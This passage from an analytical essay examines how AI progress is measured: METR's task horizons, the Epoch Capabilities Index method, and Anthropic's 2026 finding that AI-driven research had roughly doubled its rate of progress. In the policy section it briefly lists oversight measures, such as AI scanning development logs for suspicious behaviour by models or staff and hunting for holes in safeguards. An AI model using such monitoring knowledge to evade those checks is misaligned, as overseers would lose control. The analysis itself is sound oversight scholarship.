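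Differences in context also widen the gap. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might finish the same work in 30 minutes, so a company would count it as a 30-minute task. METR had also said that it expected horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 40-fold gap is consistent with that, and with the modest speed-ups in METR's developer trials. The gap is a strong reason not to read a 40-hour horizon as the ability to do a week of an engineer's job.

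Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or the extrapolated METR trend would predict. A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain the slow growth, because it would shorten every horizon by a similar factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Employees may have given harder work to better models, which would hold the measured horizon down. Four months at one company is too short a period to show that METR's trend does not hold for ordinary research jobs, but a year or two of equally slow growth on comparable work would show it.

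### Tests of judgment

Nearly all of METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check, so AI may improve faster at them than at other work, as it may have done in mathematics. Epoch AI raises this concern about its own finding that progress has sped up, because the measures that show the speedup mostly cover programming and mathematics.

For the November 2026 update, METR added tasks that require judgment and that people have to mark. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

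The same report rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In Faisal's account, no model cleared the bar on this kind of work. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile fully, but a design could meet a minimum standard and still be of no use to researchers who already have better ideas. Someone who counted only useful designs would have recorded zero in both years and missed the improvement.

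But the verdicts are too coarse to give a doubling time. Nobody knows whether the distance from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is larger or smaller than the distance from "borderline above" to a design METR would adopt. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread gradually like earlier technologies, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

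## Anthropic's safety threshold for faster progress

Most AI safety rules depend on a level of capability, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, also has a threshold that depends on the slope. It applies when AI progress doubles in speed and AI's own work on AI research is a plausible cause. Anthropic is concerned that such an acceleration could bring many dangerous capabilities in quick succession, with little time to prepare for any of them. The company announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold.

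### The wording of the threshold

Version 3.4 of the policy has been in force since 8 July 2026. Its threshold for automated research and development (R&D) is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration".

The threshold for dramatic acceleration requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. Anthropic must also find it plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to AI automating research or engineering, and not to more staff, more compute or general productivity. Finally, it must seem likely that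 continuing the trend would produce even greater acceleration.

A footnote defines doubling as making two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. For example, if compute and methods each used to improve threefold a year, their combined gain was ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean a yearly gain of 81-fold, not 18-fold.

Anthropic clarified this threshold twice in 2026. According to its record of changes, the February wording could have meant doubling researchers' productivity, so the April version specified that it meant AI capabilities. The July version covered the case where overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because other factors might keep cancelling out AI's contribution. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting this part of the threshold, as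 long as its overall slope did not change.

### What Anthropic has to do

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing AI. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped a pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. The current policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to take instead:

- fund ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers
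- keep logs of all critical AI development work, and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- test its models systematically for harmful tendencies
- become better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one independent expert

The policy also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. Developers past the threshold should make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor malicious employees could use their models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, but it commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make that argument, or if all its relevant competitors can make the argument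 and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross the threshold. That definition suits a capability level, which a single model can reach, but a rate of progress is measured across a series of models. The policy does not explain which model counts as highly capable if Anthropic meets the threshold through progress it expects but has not yet seen.

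### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The policy does not name a measure of aggregate capabilities. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks because no single test can separate both weak and strong models. The index uses the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues proposed, with separate values for each model m and benchmark b:

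score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's ability. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%. α_b is the benchmark's steepness, or how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores.

In an invented example, two older models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, but a new model has taken only the hard one.

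| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73.1% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Middle | 88.1% | 11.9% | 2 |
| New | – | 50.0% | 3 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. The log-odds of a model's score on that test then equal its ability, which is 1 for the old model and 2 for the middle one. On the hard test, the log-odds for these two models are −4 and −2. One unit of ability adds 2 to the log-odds, so the hard test's steepness is 2. The log-odds reach zero one unit above the middle model's ability, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 3.

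If the old model had scored 4.7% on the hard test, the steepness would be 1 and the difficulty 4. The new model's ability would then be 4, and its lead over the middle model would double, even though neither model's score had changed. On a test with 100 tasks, about three more correct answers from the old model would make this difference. A real index uses many more tests and models, so it is much less sensitive to any one score, but it still relies on tests that both older and newer models have taken.

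Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method. Few scores link these internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so a model's score on Anthropic's index can't be compared directly with its score on Epoch AI's. To look for acceleration, analysts plot the index scores over time, fit one straight line before a break point and another after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

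### METR's assessment

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time staff and interviewing about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

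METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR produced several estimates of how much faster progress had become since October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
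|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main calculation implies that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate. This estimate is very close to the policy's factor of two, but its interval extends well above and below two. Estimates from different methods vary even more, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

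METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including them would hide some of Anthropic's real acceleration. The policy does not specify whose past progress sets the baseline, so it allows either comparison.

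Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its broadest conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also warns that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore examine the calculation from the index, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest.

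Progress sped up more than some close observers had expected. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### From the August report to the November announcement

METR had been questioning Anthropic's reports on this risk since the spring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's argument for that conclusion inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

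The next report, in August, covered that possibility. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes signs that automated research was accelerating and an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, then the company's best. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

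The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

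In early November, Anthropic said in the documents for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

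Anthropic announced in its amended filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects. Acting on a forecast is sensible for a rule meant to give early warning, since waiting for a clear doubling could require another year of data. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, and the August report shows how much depends on how a company words an estimate near the threshold.

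### A jump or a steeper slope

A model that is unusually good for its date can make a trend look steeper than it is. Claude Mythos could have had this effect, because it belonged to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus series. If it had caused a one-time jump in scores and progress had then continued at the old rate, two trend lines forced to meet at October 2025 would still show an acceleration.

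Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone allow this reading, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. The unreleased models kept improving quickly after Mythos, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also rejects the idea that there was only a jump.

A jump combined with a smaller change of slope is harder to rule out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, gave a ratio of 1.69.

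The later trend on METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, the earlier trend rose by about 15 points a year. A slope 1.63 times the earlier one would add between 24 and 25 points in a year, so a jump of four or five points would make up the difference. The two explanations therefore imply almost the same total gain for the past year. Their forecasts for the coming year differ by only four or five points, which is not much on an index where a single model can be several points above or below the trend. But a ratio of 1.9 is close to the policy's factor of two, while 1.63 is clearly below it.

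Epoch AI used a fit of this kind in its own study of acceleration, and included a version with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope. The same test on Anthropic's scores, with the break at Mythos, would show how much allowing for a jump improves the fit. The result might not be conclusive, because so few models have come out since Mythos.

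There is also so little data that excluding some models changes the slope noticeably. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent slope rose to about 35 points a year, higher than with them included. If it stayed that high for long, the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may have improved this fast because Anthropic was using Mythos to train them, which would let them catch up for a while. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached double.

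### What a point on the index is worth

Gregory Lewis's objection that AI capability has "no good y-axis" applies to this threshold. A threshold based on doubling works only if a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point lower down. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the ratio of the two slopes unchanged, but stretching only part of the scale would change it. If Anthropic's models gained 15 points in one year and 29 in the next, but each of the later points was worth half as much as an earlier one, progress would not have accelerated.

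Lewis argues that no one can rule this out from the scores. The index's even spacing depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, with benchmarks differing only in difficulty and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores would give only a ranking. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the size of the gap between 130 and 145 depends on how psychologists built the scale.

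The choice of tests is another problem, because people design new benchmarks to separate the models of their time, so the tests can follow the models' strengths. Lewis found that, in Epoch AI's index, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding and reasoning. Part of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 could therefore come from testing reasoning models on reasoning. Anthropic's index may be more exposed to this problem. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that it differs from Epoch AI's because it contains more coding and agentic tasks. Most of Anthropic's tests are internal, so outsiders cannot check whether the mix changed after October 2025.

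The objection about units has a partial answer. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, general ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each point on such a scale corresponds to a fixed multiple of compute with the same training recipe, so "twice as fast" means squaring the yearly multiple. This is how the policy's footnote gets from 9 to 81. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy stated the threshold in these terms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra compute, had grown about 35-fold a year, so double the rate would be roughly 1,000-fold.

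The threshold therefore has a definite meaning only if the relation between index points and compute holds for current models. Ruan and colleagues measured it on public models that are now at least two years old, before reinforcement learning took up so much of developers' compute. Anthropic has the data to repeat the measurement on its own models. Even if the relation holds, it would not show that a doubled rate makes AI twice as useful or dangerous. METR avoids the broadest claims by limiting its conclusion to well-specified tasks, but this does not solve the problem of spacing.

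Measures with natural units, such as dollars, can also mislead. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth would speed up even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI grew faster, because Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was increasing.

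### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI.

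The blogger nostalgebraist, who had found GPT-3 disappointing, offered a rival explanation after METR's assessment. The post *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that progress in OpenAI's models had already sped up about twofold in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but showed a similar twofold acceleration in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused the first acceleration, the second could be the same improvement reaching Anthropic a year later. Nobody attributed the 2024 acceleration to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much.

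This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since the earlier trend then contains OpenAI's acceleration. METR's published view is partly compatible with this explanation, because METR accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025, but the two differ on why progress has stayed fast. The interviews do not settle this either. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor, and a third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI that Anthropic redacted.

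Later data could help distinguish between the explanations. A single improvement in training should raise the slope once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should keep raising it. AI assistance should also produce a second acceleration at OpenAI, whose researchers use agents heavily. dprkay cites an OpenAI graph on which researchers at the 90th percentile were using $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August.

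Cotra asks how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double. Progress comes from both compute and better methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods contribute about 0.3 to a yearly gain of 0.55, which implies a factor of 2.8. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because AI may not explain the whole acceleration.

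Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour:

improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

Labour has to become four to nine times as productive for methods to improve two to three times as fast with the same compute. Cotra raises this requirement to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. This is close to Cotra's figure but supports it only weakly, because METR's own research has found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

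Data on code suggest a smaller effect. By July 2026 Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code on average, and METR (2026) proposed a formula for converting this into an overall speed-up, U:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

g is how much faster AI makes coding, β is the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. As σ approaches 1, U approaches g^β, and code output rises by a factor of g. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code would make the researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

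That is well below Cotra's range of four to nine, but the formula counts only AI's help with coding. AI may also speed up choosing experiments and interpreting results, and the models improved after July. If these factors don't explain the gap, AI must account for less of the acceleration than Cotra supposes. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so METR's 80% is best treated as an informed guess.

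The forecast depends more on what caused the acceleration than on the current slope. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. dprkay lists some possible limits, including the cost of the AI each researcher uses and the share of compute already going to reinforcement learning. If the main cause was the late arrival of reinforcement learning, there would be no reason to expect the slope to keep rising.

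### Trends in official oversight

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses trends differently. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and describe the precautions that each tier requires. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

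Under the Code, reaching a level triggers the precautions, and the slope helps developers prepare in time. If a developer's next tier is 30 points away on a capability index, it has two years to prepare at 15 points a year and about one year at 29. An error in the slope would make the developer early or late with its precautions, but it would still have to take them on reaching the tier. With Anthropic's threshold, the same error could determine whether the rule applies. A weakness of the Code is that a developer may discover only after training that it has reached a tier, so a range of forecast dates is more useful than a single one.

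The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, publishes trends but attaches no rule to them. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. On apprentice-level tasks, average success had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The institute runs its own tests on models from several companies, so its trends do not depend on one developer's internal benchmarks or redactions. Its figures cover particular skills, so they are easier to interpret than a general index, but they would not directly show whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR could study this only with data from inside Anthropic.
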